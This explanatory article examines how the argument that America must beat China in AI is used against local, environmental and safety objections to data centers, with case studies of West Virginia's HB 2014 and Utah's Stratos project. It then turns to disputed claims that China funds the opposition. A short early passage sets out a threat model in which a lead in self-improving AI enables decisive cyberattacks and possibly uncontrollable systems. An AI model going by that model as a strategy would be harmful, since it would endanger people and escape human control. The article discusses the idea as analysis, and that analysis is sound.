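# The argument that America must beat China, and its use against local and safety objections to AI construction

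## What the race argument says and who has the power to decide

The race argument is the claim that officials should favor speed when deciding on a project or a rule, because otherwise a rival country, usually China, will lead in artificial intelligence (AI). In the United States, developers, governors and members of Congress use it against people who object to data centers (the buildings full of computers on which companies train and run AI models), to the power plants that supply them, or to looser AI rules. These objections are mostly about water, noise, dirty air, electricity bills, or the danger of the AI systems themselves, rather than which country leads.

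A fight in West Virginia is a small example of the pattern. Late in March 2025 Pamela Moe, who lives in Tucker County, found a legal notice in the local paper. A company she had never heard of, Fundamental Data, wanted an air permit for a gas-fired power plant near the towns of Thomas and Davis. Its representatives later said the plant and its data centers could cover 10,000 acres. Meanwhile the state legislature was finishing House Bill 2014, which stops counties and towns from regulating large data centers. Mountain State Spotlight, a West Virginia news outlet, reported that residents petitioned Governor Patrick Morrisey for a veto. Their concerns included a daughter's asthma, protected land, and having no say.

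Morrisey signed the bill on April 30. He said America had to produce far more power "or China will win the technological battle that will determine our future" (Adams, *Morrisey signs data center/microgrid bill*, 2025). He answered county commissions that wanted more of the tax revenue by saying that the money was new and they would see plenty of it. Adams recorded no answer from him on noise or zoning.

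### The premises

Written out, the argument runs like this:

1. It matters a great deal that this country, and not its rival, leads in AI.
2. The lead depends on how fast the country builds computing capacity and power, or on how freely its companies develop AI.
3. The project or rule in dispute makes a real difference to that speed.
4. The difference is worth more than the harm the objectors fear.

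Therefore officials should decide for speed.

How much the first premise matters depends on what one expects AI to become. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes a "dominance doctrine" that gives the premise the most weight. Its adherents expect AI systems to eventually take over most AI research. Progress would then compound, so the gap between leader and follower would widen where it would once have closed. A small lead at the right moment would be decisive, because the leader could turn it into weapons, such as cyberattacks that disable an enemy's ability to retaliate, and force every other AI program to stop. The doctrine also assumes that the leader can control what it has built. People who share the forecast but not that assumption expect a catastrophe whoever wins. Others think AI will replace a great deal of human work without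 upsetting the military balance, and they value leading in AI more like leading in any other important industry. Governors who invoke the race at bill signings do not usually specify which of these views they hold.

The third premise is the most problematic in a local dispute. If Tucker County turns a developer away and the developer builds in Ohio, the United States may lose some time, but it loses no computing power. West Virginia's lawmakers seem to have been thinking about competition with other states, Virginia in particular, as well as with China. In the findings of *West Virginia Code §5B-2-21a*, they wrote that China was positioning itself to lead the world in data centers, and that West Virginia was the best place in the United States to put one, partly because it had the lightest regulation in the country. They did give one security reason for building outside Loudoun County, Virginia,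 which is that its heavy concentration of data centers invites cyberattacks and espionage. That reason supports spreading data centers out, but it doesn't justify taking away another county's noise ordinance.

Only the fourth premise addresses the objection. It requires weighing months of national progress against a town's water or a child's lungs, and Morrisey made no such comparison in his recorded remarks. An official who sets an objection aside without answering it, or who removes the objectors' power to decide, has overridden it. The objection may have been a bad one, but nobody has shown that it was.

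### Four forms of the argument

Morrisey argues that the country needs speed to win. *America's AI Action Plan*, which the Trump administration released in July 2025, argues that AI dominance requires faster permitting because American energy capacity has stagnated since the 1970s while China has built out its grid. To apply this argument to a particular site, one would need to know that the permit, rather than a shortage of turbines, chips or customers, is delaying construction.

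Other speakers present the project itself as a defense asset. Kevin O'Leary, the television investor behind a very large data center proposed for Box Elder County, Utah, named the Pentagon as a possible user of what he called "a very secure site," in an interview replayed in WNYC's *The small Utah county fighting a massive data center*. Deseret News' *Box Elder County commissioners OK controversial data center proposal* (2026) reports that when the county's commissioners approved the plans, their chairman cited national security alongside jobs. A military contract would be useful evidence for the defense claim, since almost any large computing site could serve the military.

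A third group targets laws instead of buildings, arguing that rules handicap the country. Senator Ted Cruz made this argument when he announced a 2025 hearing on the AI race. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) collects similar statements from companies. OpenAI told the White House in March 2025 that state AI laws could hurt American competitiveness and undermine national security. Google asked for federal preemption of state laws on frontier models, which would bar states from making or enforcing their own rules for the most capable AI systems. To support this argument, evidence has to show how much delay or expense a rule causes, and that this is enough to change who leads.

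Finally, some speakers say or hint that opponents serve China. According to Fortune (2026), O'Leary suggested on Fox News that online misinformation from China might be driving opposition to his Utah project. This shifts attention from the objections to who prompted them. Claims about water spread by Chinese accounts could be true or false, and a county would still have to measure the water to find out.

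### From academic warning to federal policy

Talk of an AI race is older than the data center boom. In 2017 Vladimir Putin said that the nation leading in AI would "become the ruler of the world," and China set a goal of global leadership in AI by 2030. Academics soon began to worry about the rhetoric itself. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, the Cambridge researchers Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) observed that people were using it well beyond military matters, and they examined its risks separately from those of an actual race. One danger they named was that developers would have a reason to cut corners. *Killer Apps* (2019), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, similarly warned that the "arms race" narrative was a mistaken view of AI's risks that created new ones.

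Companies had already used the rivalry with China to defend themselves. Mark Zuckerberg's notes for his 2018 Senate testimony, which Abiri cites, included the argument that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. Politicians of both parties accepted the premise of the race argument, though not always its conclusion. Joe Biden said in his farewell address in January 2025 that America, not China, must lead in AI, and he also asked for safeguards.

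Donald Trump treated the race as a reason to deregulate within days of taking office. His Executive Order 14179 made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance," and West Virginia's legislators copied that phrase into their data center statute less than three months later. On July 23, 2025, he extended the policy to construction. The White House's *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025) opens by citing the American lead in technologies essential to national security, and it covers data centers and the transmission lines that power them. The order directs federal agencies to offer loans, grants and tax incentives and to fast-track permits, according to the Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *President Trump Orders Expedited Permitting for Data Centers*.

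### The "Regulation Sacrifice"

In August 2025, Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, named the deregulatory version of the argument "Regulation Sacrifice" and tried to refute it on its own terms. He defines it as the belief that gaining even a month on a rival protects a country better than early oversight could by making AI less dangerous. A government that holds this belief, which Abiri summarizes as "win first, tidy up later," will put off regulating until it has an unassailable lead.

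He argues that the bet makes sense only if the lead lasts, oversight slows development enough to matter, and getting there first adds more security than hasty, lightly governed deployment takes away. He questions whether the lead will last, citing benchmark gaps between the best American and Chinese models that shrank sharply in about a year, and the spread of knowledge through open releases, leaks, cheaper training, and researchers who change jobs. He also disputes the supposed drag from oversight, arguing that clear rules often help companies by reducing uncertainty, though he acknowledges that much of the research on regulation and innovation concerns environmental rules, not AI. He expects deregulation to harm security by making cyberattacks and disinformation easier in the near term and biological weapons easier later, and in the long run by leaving people with systems they cannot control.

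The title refers to how each government treats the other's haste as a reason for its own. Abiri qualifies the parallel, noting that Beijing dropped a blanket licensing requirement from its 2023 rules for generative AI but kept security assessments and strict controls on content.

Abiri's case against the lasting lead is weaker than it looks, because believers in the dominance doctrine need a lead only when AI research starts to run itself, not one that lasts under present conditions. He concedes that the sacrifice might be rational if a year of superiority brought decisive strategic benefits. The disagreement is then about whether such a moment is coming and whether anyone could control the system that arrives with it, and past benchmark scores cannot answer either question.

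Abiri writes about AI oversight, but his question about drag also applies to zoning. Morrisey said developers could build in West Virginia in 24 to 30 months instead of six to eight years if they used a microgrid, a private power supply outside the ordinary utility process. He gave no figure for delays caused by county rules on noise or land use.

### Who decides what

In the United States no single official says yes or no to a data center. Several bodies each control a piece, under different laws.

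| Decision | Who usually makes it | What limits that power |
|---|---|---|
| Zoning, site plans, building permits | City or county | Existing zoning, lawsuits, and the state legislature |
| Air permits | State environmental agency, under federal clean air law | The agency considers emissions, not noise or land use |
| Electricity rates for homes and businesses | State utility commission | The legislature can exempt a project |
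| Wholesale power sales and interstate transmission | Federal Energy Regulatory Commission | It does not choose sites for data centers |
| Use of federal public land | Federal land agencies | Terms set by Congress, and usually a study of environmental effects |
| AI law for the whole country | Congress | States can pass their own AI laws until Congress preempts them |

Local officials often have less power to refuse a data center than people at public meetings suppose. In Colorado Springs, city staff could approve a proposed data center themselves, subject to appeal, because the site was already zoned for one, according to Axios' *Revolt over data center points to rising resistance in Colorado Springs* (2026). Commissioners in Hood County, Texas, spent hours disputing whether state law let them pause development at all, The Texas Tribune reported. Officials in Saline Township, Michigan, which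 has about 2,000 residents, opposed a data center; landowners and developers sued, and the township settled, according to Illinois Times. Approval under these conditions is poor evidence that anyone found the race argument convincing, because the law may have left officials little room to refuse.

States can also take back local authority, and the Regulatory Review's *Jockeying for Control of AI Data Centers* describes several that have done so. In West Virginia, a data center that draws 90 megawatts or more for its computing equipment is exempt from local zoning, noise and lighting rules, building permits, inspections and licenses, according to the summary in the West Virginia Data Economy Office's *High Impact Data Center Program* (2025). The law also frees the new private microgrids from the state utility commission's control over rates. It is less clear how much authority the counties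 lost in practice. The Office of the Governor of West Virginia's *Governor Morrisey, Legislative Leaders Announce Unified Plan for Responsible Data Center Development* claims that more than 50 of the state's 55 counties had no mechanism for approving or denying such projects. If that is right, most counties lost only the chance to create one.

Federal preemption threatens state rules for AI systems more than state rules for data centers. The Trump administration has asked Congress to preempt state AI laws, but according to The Regulatory Review, the December 2025 executive order behind that request would exempt state data center laws from the proposed statute. A state could therefore lose its AI safety act but keep its limits on data center construction.

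Different decision-makers may consider different things. A legislature can weigh anything, including competition with China. A county commission ruling on a rezoning has some discretion, but it answers to voters who drink the local water. A federal official acting under a statute that mentions defense or emergencies can cite national security as a legal ground for an order. State air engineers can consider very little. At a June 2025 hearing on the Tucker County permit, they told more than 300 people that water, noise, light and zoning were outside their control. When one engineer suggested talking to local officials, someone shouted that those officials had "been cut out of the process."

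### Testing whether the argument mattered

The race argument comes up in so many of these disputes that its presence is little evidence that it affected the decision. Three questions help to judge whether it did. Did someone make the argument to the person or body that decided, and not just on television? Does the written decision rely on it? Would the decision probably have been the same without it?

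The last question is the hardest to answer because nobody can rerun a vote. The best evidence is usually what officials said when they had to defend the decision against a specific objection, and whether jobs, tax revenue or a legal duty would have been reason enough without the China argument.

West Virginia's law passes the first two parts, because the governor made the argument in public and the legislators put it in the statute. It fails the third, because it would probably have passed if nobody had mentioned China. When Delegate Evan Hansen tried to restore local control on the House floor, Delegate Clay Riley defended the bill by talking about investment and jobs, according to Mountain State Spotlight. The House rejected the amendment by voice vote and passed the bill 88 to 12. In 2026 two Republicans tried again with limits on water use, a 500-foot buffer zone and a right for residents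 to petition. Their colleagues replied that no developer would then want to come to West Virginia, as Coyne reported in *'Empty promises:' Residents lament lack of protections as data center developments unfold* (2026), and the amendment failed 6 to 87. Both times the reported worry was that investors would go elsewhere.

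## The Stratos data center in Box Elder County, Utah

West Virginia's lawmakers took power from all their counties at once, whereas in Utah a state agency took over a single project and needed the county's agreement first. The project, Stratos, is a data center campus with its own gas-fired power plant. O'Leary Digital, which Kevin O'Leary founded with its chief executive, Paul Palandjian, wants to build it in the Hansel Valley, an undeveloped part of Box Elder County near the Great Salt Lake. The project area covers about 40,000 acres of private land, nearly three times the area of Manhattan.

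### How MIDA works

The agency is the Military Installation Development Authority, or MIDA. Utah's legislature created it in 2007 to develop underused military land with private companies, a few years after Hill Air Force Base survived a national round of closures. Knox and Cabrera (2026), in *5 things to know about MIDA*, write that it has many of the powers of a city, including the power to issue bonds, levy taxes and decide how people use the land in its project areas. But its board is unelected. The governor appoints five of the seven voting members, and the leaders of the two legislative chambers appoint one each. When Stratos came up, the chair was Stuart Adams, also president of the state Senate.

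A MIDA project area must include some military land. Under the statute, which FindLaw reproduces, it can also include private land that doesn't touch the military land if the owner consents and, outside city limits, the county commission also consents. Before adopting a plan, the board must find that the project serves a public purpose, makes economic sense, and promotes the community's health and safety, among other things, but it does not have to find that the armed forces need the project. For Stratos, the military land included the northern part of the Utah Test and Training Range, in the same county.

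Under Utah Code's *Authority Creation and Powers*, county ordinances on land use and health stop applying to private land once it is inside a project area. If another law requires a local government's consent, MIDA gives that consent. The county's one big decision is therefore whether to let the land in. It can't reverse that decision, because the statute makes the county's consent "irrevocable" and lets MIDA rely on it when signing contracts and issuing bonds.

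People had already accused MIDA of using the word "military" too loosely. One of its earlier projects, at the Deer Valley ski resort, produced a 381-room hotel with 100 rooms at special rates for service members and veterans. Rod Moser, a candidate for the state House, wrote that officials were "using military applications as an excuse to steal the land" (TownLift, 2026). A data center has a more plausible defense use than a ski hotel, but the law doesn't require MIDA to show how much defense use a project will have.

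### From referral to vote

The governor's economic development office referred Stratos to MIDA in January 2026. Paul Morris, MIDA's executive director, later told the county commissioners that the office had recognized the military use of a hyperscale, or very large, data center. He said that MIDA often rejects proposals with no military component, and that this one fulfilled a national security goal. He also mentioned a nearby gas pipeline, fiber lines and an educated workforce. According to the Utah Governor's Office's *Frequently Asked Questions Stratos Project Area*, the undersecretary of the Air Force had asked MIDA to find places for independent power and computing. The document names no military tenant or contract.

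The county commissioners say they first heard of the plan from MIDA on March 25. *County commissioners had two meetings about Stratos data center* (Carlisle, 2026) reports that they met about it twice before anyone told the public. Their first public meeting about it was on April 22. Two days later, MIDA's board unanimously passed five measures on Stratos in about an hour. These included the project area plan, development standards that would serve as the land use code, and an agreement with the county. The plan would take effect only if the county consented.

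The commission voted on Monday, May 4, at the county fairgrounds in Tremonton, twelve days after the first public county meeting on the project. Box Elder County (2026) posted an agenda that listed a discussion among the commissioners and two resolutions, but no public comment. Hundreds of people came, most of them opposed. The three commissioners voted from a small antechamber, according to Box Elder News Journal's *Controversial data center to move forward after commission vote*, and approved both resolutions unanimously. One resolution consented to putting the private land into MIDA's project area, and the other approved the agreement with MIDA on services and revenue.

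### What supporters said about China and security

O'Leary wore a black-and-yellow "Utah National Security" hat on several television programs, and in late April he told *Fox and Friends* that the project's size "shows the Chinese and the rest of the world we're not messing around." KUER's *Why 'Utah National Security' is a big data center talking point* reports that Governor Spencer Cox made similar arguments before he acknowledged the backlash.

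The pitch to the MIDA board was a little different, judging by the draft minutes (MIDA, 2026). O'Leary spoke about the national importance of AI infrastructure and praised Utah for moving quickly. General Sean Fulenbaugh, speaking for the Utah National Guard, told the board that energy resilience, AI capabilities and military partnerships mattered to national security. Michael Moore, another military speaker, said the project could help Hill Air Force Base replace some old buildings sooner, though that benefit seems to come more from the project's money than from its computers.

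The minutes mention competition with other states but not China, although they are only a summary and someone may have brought it up. MIDA could have taxed the data center's energy at up to 6 percent, but the board chose 0.5 percent to keep the project competitive. Senator Jerry Stevenson, the vice chair, warned against taxes that would make it uncompetitive. As in West Virginia, the competition that affected the terms of the deal was with other American states.

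### The commissioners' reasons

The commissioners' chairman mentioned national security and jobs. Otherwise, the commissioners said they wanted a "seat at the table," according to Utah Citizens' Counsel's *Power, Water, and Preemption*. The land had no zoning, and they thought they would have little leverage over the developer without a formal agreement. Commissioner Lee Perry was still giving roughly this explanation in December.

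The governor's office expected the agreement to bring the county $30 million a year in the initial phases and up to $108 million a year once the campus was complete. The developer promised another $16.2 million up front for costs such as police and fire services.

A speaker at the commission's June 10 meeting also appealed to property rights, telling the commissioners that they had voted to let people sell their property, "which is your constitutional obligation" (The Salt Lake Tribune, 2026). The county has made a milder version of this argument in court, saying it "merely agreed" to a request from MIDA and the landowners. But the consent resolution changed whose rules the buyer has to follow, and a right to sell land doesn't determine that.

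The point about leverage is better, but it leaves out the commissioners' power to refuse, since MIDA could not include the land unless the county agreed. If they had refused, O'Leary might have tried to build on unzoned land with only state permits. The county could then have zoned the land or imposed a moratorium (a temporary legal halt) on data centers, and within seven months it had done both for everyone else. It's unclear whether new rules would have bound a project already under way, and the commissioners didn't try to find out.

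### Water, air and the lake

Water was the residents' main concern. Many paid a $15 fee to file objections to the transfer of 1,900 acre-feet of water (about 620 million gallons) from a ranch to the project, according to Ars Technica's *We pissed off a lot of people* (2026). On May 6, two days after the county vote, the applicant withdrew its first request to the state and said it would file again.

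The governor's office replied that Stratos would cool its computers with air and a sealed loop of recirculating fluid. It said the project would have "no continuous water draw" and would use about as much water each day as a large office complex. The water would come from existing farm and ranch rights, and the project would consume less than agriculture did.

The new application, filed in October, makes the comparison with an office complex hard to defend. It covers the power plant as well as the computers, and puts water consumption at about 987 acre-feet a year, or roughly 880,000 gallons a day. Palandjian compares this to the water use of a golf course in southern Utah, and says a coal plant would use about ten times as much. The figure may be too low. Ben Abbott, an ecologist who runs the nonprofit Grow the Flow, told KSL's *Stratos Project water application reveals new details on massive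 data center* that if the plant used gas engines, it would have to generate 10 to 100 times more power from the same amount of water than the best existing facilities. He said there was no example like it anywhere if it used combined-cycle turbines. The application's documents describe the plant both ways. O'Leary's team did not immediately respond to KSL's questions about this.

Residents also worried about the Great Salt Lake, which is already drying up. The governor's office pointed out that the nearest data center building would be about 10 miles from the lake, farther than Salt Lake City is. That distance doesn't matter if the project uses water that would otherwise have flowed into the lake. KSL's *Environmental groups file challenge to Stratos data center water-use application* reports that five groups made that argument in a formal protest on December 1. They said the water is "hydrologically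 connected" to the lake and asked the state to reject the application.

Palandjian answered them more specifically. He said that very little of the ranch's irrigation water leaves the ranch now, that the company has capped its water use below what the land consumes today, and that a 2.5-mile pipeline would carry leftover water closer to the lake. He also promised to publish meter readings every year. These claims may be wrong, but they address the objection, and the state's water engineers can check them.

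There was much less to check about air pollution. The governor's office said the Division of Air Quality would assess emissions and require controls, but nobody had yet filed the notice that starts that process. Residents worried about exhaust from a multi-gigawatt gas plant therefore had no state assessment to examine yet.

Officials gave a similar reply to complaints about the rushed approval. The governor's office called the votes "just the beginning." People could comment on the state permits, and MIDA would set up a review committee with members recommended by the county. Residents will have real opportunities to comment, but, as in Tucker County, each body will consider only its own subject. None will reconsider whether the county should have let MIDA take the land at all, which is what people came to the fairgrounds to argue about.

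### What the developers cut

Cox gave the developers feedback in May, after the protests. Palandjian said in KSL's *Box Elder County data center plans quietly edging ahead* that, as a result, the project would limit the first phase of its power plant to 1.5 gigawatts, add energy sources other than natural gas over time, and use "the most environmentally sensitive cooling technology available."

Sandor (2026) reported in *O'Leary agrees to dramatically reduce Stratos Project data center footprint* that the developers agreed on June 4 to reduce the amount of land the project would use. Ars Technica reported that the plans had been halved, while other accounts said the project would shrink to a quarter of its original size.

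The planned power supply changed much less. People involved in Stratos have said that it could eventually generate up to 9 gigawatts. The October water application still describes 7.5 gigawatts, in fifteen blocks of 500 megawatts, serving eleven clusters of data center buildings. That is at most about a sixth less. The 1.5-gigawatt limit applies only to the first phase, so the rest of the plant could still be built later. A smaller footprint helps people who care about grazing land or wildlife habitat, but it does little for those worried about smoke or water, since both depend mostly on how much power the plant generates and how.

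### The moratorium and the primaries

On June 10 the county commission put a 180-day moratorium on new data centers. It did not apply to Stratos because MIDA projects "do not go through the standard local land use approval processes," the county explained, according to FOX 13. The commissioners had already given up their power over Stratos, the data center most of the protesters cared about, so the moratorium could affect only possible future data centers.

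Perry and another commissioner, Boyd Bingham, lost their seats in the Republican primary that month. The controversy over Stratos contributed to both defeats, according to KSL's *After Stratos controversy, Box Elder County leaders ban big data centers*. Adams, the Senate president and MIDA chair, also lost his primary. His case is harder to read. He is from Layton, which is in a different county, and he had already faced scrutiny for accepting campaign donations from developers of MIDA projects. (He said that donations were entirely separate from his policy decisions.)

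The defeated commissioners stay in office until January, and their defeat did not undo the consent they had given.

### Whether residents can vote on it

On May 8 a group called Box Elder Accountability Referendum, or BEAR, filed papers for a referendum to undo the commission's consent. Utah law lets residents petition for a public vote only on local government actions that make law. In late May the county attorney, Stephen Hadfield, concluded that the commission's decisions did not. He said he was "legally bound to reject" the applications, according to KSL's *Box Elder County officials rebuff effort to force ballot questions*, and that he expected the sponsors to appeal.

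His reasoning is based on the distinction between legislative and administrative acts. A legislative act creates "new laws of general applicability based on weighing broad policy considerations," the county said, as quoted in the Daily Herald. An administrative act carries out an existing law. The county says its consent resolution carried out the MIDA statute, and the agreement with MIDA was a specific contract under an existing plan. It adds that the consent is irrevocable anyway.

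BEAR's supporters sued on June 3. In late July, the county and O'Leary Digital asked the court to dismiss the case, according to KSL's *O'Leary Digital, Box Elder County press court to dismiss*. The company argued that the commission had "merely implemented existing law."

This argument has some merit, since the commission dealt with particular parcels and a particular project, not a rule for the whole county. But the MIDA statute only set out how the county could consent. It didn't require consent or give the commissioners any criteria for deciding. They could refuse for any reason, which looks a lot like making policy. Their choice also permanently replaced one body of land use law with another across 40,000 acres.

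The word "irrevocable" can also be read in more than one way. The county argues that a referendum would revoke the consent, which the statute forbids. But the word could also mean something narrower, a guarantee to MIDA and its lenders that a later commission won't back out. On that reading, the consent might not be final until voters have had their chance to challenge it. In September, before the judge had ruled, Banta (2026) reported in *A fight over one word* that whether a referendum could be held depended on both whether the consent was irrevocable and whether the decisions were administrative.

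The claim that the county approved Stratos for the good of the country makes it harder to call the approval routine administration. If the commissioners weighed national security and jobs against water and clean air, they were weighing broad policy considerations, which is part of the county's own definition of a legislative act. The chairman's remark doesn't prove that they weighed these things, and the definition has other parts.

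Mark Shepherd, a MIDA board member who had voted for the project, said at a forum in Brigham City that if the opponents' challenge goes ahead, their wishes should be honored, according to KSL's *Data center backer says foes' wishes should be honored*.

In one of two other lawsuits, the nonprofit Alliance for a Better Utah and five anonymous residents are asking a court to nullify MIDA's and the county's approvals, which they say violated their rights (Martin, 2026, *Lawsuit claims MIDA and Box Elder County violated rights*). In the other, several opponents are suing O'Leary, who had suggested without evidence that China was paying some of his critics. All three cases were pending at the start of October, and the November election did not include a vote on Stratos.

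### Where the project stands

On December 2, 2026, the commissioners unanimously banned large data centers from the unincorporated parts of the county. Developers can still build data centers in properly zoned areas if the facilities need less than 10 megawatts of power and less than 10 acre-feet of water a year. The ban doesn't apply to Stratos, which would need 750 times that much power and almost 100 times that much water. The commissioners also zoned all the previously unzoned land. Perry told KSL that he would have preferred to have a law like this years ago.

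Stratos is moving ahead slowly. In October, Palandjian said it was "not on hold" and was in "pre-development," with engineering and environmental studies under way. The Division of Water Rights still has to decide on the water application.

### Did the race argument matter?

O'Leary and the military speakers made a security argument to MIDA's board, and Morris made one to the county commissioners. The specific claim about beating China is easier to find on television than in the records of the two bodies that decided.

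The county's written defense relies on the MIDA statute, the landowners' request and the terms of a contract, not on security. The $30 million a year and the fear of having no leverage would probably have been enough for the commissioners to approve the project even if nobody had mentioned China.

Calling Stratos militarily useful did change who held power over the project. Without that label, the governor's office would have had no obvious reason to refer it to MIDA, and by Morris's account the agency might well have turned it away. The county's rules, including any it passed later, would then have continued to apply to the land. Residents might also have had a better claim to a referendum, because a zoning law fits the county's definition of a legislative act much more easily than a consent form does. But the label mattered because of a legal requirement that has nothing to do with China,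 so a data center with a plausible military use would have qualified even if America had no rival in AI.

The hurry also probably didn't save much time. The commission went from its first public meeting to an irrevocable vote in twelve days. The developer then took more than five months to replace the water application it had withdrawn. The commissioners could have held weeks of public hearings in that time without delaying construction.

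## The claim that China is behind local opposition

On May 11, 2026, a week after Box Elder County approved Stratos, Kevin O'Leary discussed its opponents on Fox News. He asked which adversary would want America to stop building its electrical grid and computing capacity. "There's only one: It's China," he said, according to TechSpot. He then named some of his opponents.

The usual race argument is that delay helps China, whoever causes it, but O'Leary was saying that China was causing the delay. That accuses particular people, so it needs evidence about them, not about how fast each country builds. People who made the accusation in 2026 also tended to conflate three claims: that China posts about American data centers, that it funds American groups that oppose them, and that it created the opposition. Chinese accounts do post about data centers, but nobody has publicly shown that the Chinese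 government pays for local campaigns, and it almost certainly did not create the opposition.

### How the accusation spread

As evidence, O'Leary told Fox that his team had done a "deep dive into the IP addresses" and found "two cells inside of Utah," according to Michigan Public's *The theory taking the rich by storm*, an NPR report. The supposed cells were Alliance for a Better Utah, the nonprofit that is suing over the county's approval, and Elevate Strategies, a consulting firm that helps Democrats run for office. An IP address shows roughly where a device connects to the internet, but not who is paying the person using it. Opponents of a Utah project would probably post from Utah anyway.

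Others made similar claims that month. Interior Secretary Doug Burgum said at a Breitbart News event that the opposition was not "organic and local" and that some of it was "foreign-sourced dark money." On *All-In*, a podcast hosted by wealthy tech investors, the fund manager Gavin Baker said it was "starting to feel or seem like there might be a CCP-funded campaign," meaning the Chinese Communist Party.

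On May 18 the Bitcoin Policy Institute, a nonprofit that mainly advocates for the crypto industry, published the report that most later accusers relied on. Its head of research, Sam Lyman, described Chinese state media, foreign billionaires and American leftist groups as working against American AI. The billionaires were Swiss and British as well as Chinese, according to NOTUS's *Republicans Are Investigating Anti-Data-Center Nonprofits Over Their China Ties*. People may reasonably object to Swiss money in American politics, but it isn't evidence that Beijing is involved. A phrase like "foreign-sourced" doesn't distinguish Swiss money from Chinese money.

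Three writers made the claim with increasing certainty in Washington Examiner opinion pieces. In *Don't let China sabotage our future with AI data center fearmongering* (May 17, 2026), Wayne Christian, a Texas energy regulator, wrote that Chinese propaganda outlets "may have helped fund and amplify" the activism, but added "if proven." In *Build the cloud here, or China will there* (June 9, 2026), the economist Vance Ginn began with the usual argument that blocking data centers gives China an advantage. He later said there was "some evidence that the Chinese government is directly paying specific anti-data-center groups," but didn't name any. In *War on data centers a front in vital fight for AI* (July 17, 2026), Michael Rosen of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that China "had sparked supposedly homegrown concerns," citing an OpenAI report that made no such finding.

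O'Leary, Christian and Ginn all rely on China's motive. The Chinese government would presumably welcome slower construction in America, which is a good reason to look for Chinese involvement. But it would welcome a shortage of gas turbines just as much, and nobody takes that as a sign that China arranged the shortage.

### Guthrie's letter and the inquiries that followed

On June 4 Brett Guthrie, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, raised the theory with the administration. He and two subcommittee chairmen wrote to the FBI director, Kash Patel, and to David Sacks and Michael Kratsios, who lead the president's council of science advisers. In a passage quoted by Gizmodo, they cited evidence that "strongly suggests foreign influence campaigns." They asked for a briefing by June 18. Sacks is a regular host of *All-In*, a podcast on which the theory had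 aired.

The letter relied on reports by the Bitcoin Policy Institute and Power the Future, a right-leaning energy group. Portuondo (2026) points out in *Republicans probe China's influence in data center opposition* that neither report established direct coordination between a foreign government and a particular American campaign. The reports described funding ties, similar messages and shared ideology. A reporter asked President Trump the same day whether he worried that China was funding the movement. "No, I'm not worried about it," he said. "They do things to us, and we do things to them."

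ICNL's *Investigations of US Nonprofits*, a log of congressional inquiries last updated on November 2, lists the letter but no later action by Guthrie's committee on the subject. If the briefing took place, nothing from it seems to be public.

Other lawmakers continued to seek investigations. Senator Tom Cotton asked the Justice Department for one on June 10, and six House members, including Pat Fallon, did the same in July. In September the House Science Committee asked the Sierra Club, 350.org and other groups for records about their foreign funders. Later that month the chairmen of two more House committees, Jason Smith and John Moolenaar, asked the Internal Revenue Service to examine tax-exempt groups that they said China was using, according to *China 'throwing gasoline on the fire' in AI data centers race* (Nomani and Mizell, 2026), a Fox News report. *Rep. Pat Fallon asks DOJ to investigate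 CCP links* (Zimmermann, 2026) reports that Fallon wrote to the Justice Department again on December 3, about opposition to a $5 billion project in Maryland.

The most forceful step in Congress came on July 21, when Smith's Ways and Means Committee subpoenaed BreakThrough News, Tricontinental and The People's Forum, three left-wing organizations with links to Neville Roy Singham, an American former tech executive who lives in Shanghai. But the committee had been pursuing these groups since 2025 over foreign money in tax-exempt organizations generally, and only later added data centers to its complaints.

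### What Chinese accounts posted

The best evidence of Chinese activity comes from OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 10, 2026). OpenAI had banned a cluster of ChatGPT accounts that it believed belonged to a social media team at a private Chinese technology company working for provincial-level government clients. The operators wrote prompts in Simplified Chinese, asking for short English comments in which they posed as Americans. They also asked for comic strips about rising prices in the auctions that a power grid operator holds to secure enough capacity, and posted the results on X with links to real news stories about those auctions. Heritage Foundation's *Is China Working Against U.S. Data Centers?* adds that they tried to make the cartoons look like the work of a Maryland news outlet.

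OpenAI called this the "Data Center Bandwagon" campaign and found "no evidence of meaningful breakout" beyond the campaign's own accounts. OpenAI is a lead partner in a $500 billion plan to build AI infrastructure, as the Daily Caller News Foundation noted. That makes the finding more believable, because a company that wants data centers built would have had good reason to report a successful Chinese campaign if it had found one.

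In late August X announced that it had identified about 200,000 suspected Chinese fake accounts, of which about 200, or one in a thousand, had posted about AI and energy. Axios ran the story under the headline *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* (2026), although the article itself describes the organic opposition as "very real."

Darren Linvill, who helps lead a center at Clemson University that tracks foreign influence campaigns, went looking for the posts. He found at least 59 of the accounts and 90 posts, all from a few days in January, according to The Next Web's *X said Chinese bots fuelled the data centre backlash. A researcher checked*. None of them had any engagement. He had told NPR in June that his team hadn't "found much," and that Chinese state media seemed more interested in promoting China's own data centers. (Lyman disagrees about state media. He says it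 tells Americans that data centers strain the grid while Beijing pays up to half the energy costs of its own.)

Such campaigns often get little engagement. In *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again*, DiResta recalls six fake networks, three linked to China and three to Iran, that targeted the 2022 midterm elections. Of their 705,864 tweets, 592,333 got no likes. DiResta, who used to study these operations at the Stanford Internet Observatory, thinks platforms should remove them even when they fail. She also notes that X disclosed little about the 200 accounts and didn't explain whether they were a dedicated campaign against data centers or one theme in a much larger spam operation.

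### Whether China pays American groups

In his version of the funding claim, O'Leary said there was "no question" that the Chinese Communist Party was at work. He also talked of millions from the party, according to the communications director of Alliance for a Better Utah. NPR looked up the group's tax documents and found revenue of around $200,000 in 2024, about what it had taken in each year for a decade. In June, within weeks of making the claim, O'Leary acknowledged having "no evidence" that China funded the critics he had named.

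Fox then issued a rare on-air apology for broadcasting the claim, repeating it on numerous Fox News and Fox Business shows in the last weekend of June (DePaolo, 2026, *Fox News Apologizes Over Kevin O'Leary's Claims on China*). The hosts said there was no evidence that the Utahns O'Leary named had taken Chinese money or worked with China. The apology covered only those people, so it leaves open whether China funds anyone else.

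The accusers' strongest argument concerns Singham. In a May letter, the House Ways and Means Committee (2026) cited public reporting that he and his wife had given over $20 million to one of the organizations the committee was investigating. They reportedly gave the money between 2017 and 2022 through shell companies and funds that hide a donor's identity. In a second report, which the Office of Rep. Gooden (2026) summarized for the Justice Department, the Bitcoin Policy Institute called the Party for Socialism and Liberation the "political arm" of Singham's network and said the party leads a national campaign against AI infrastructure.

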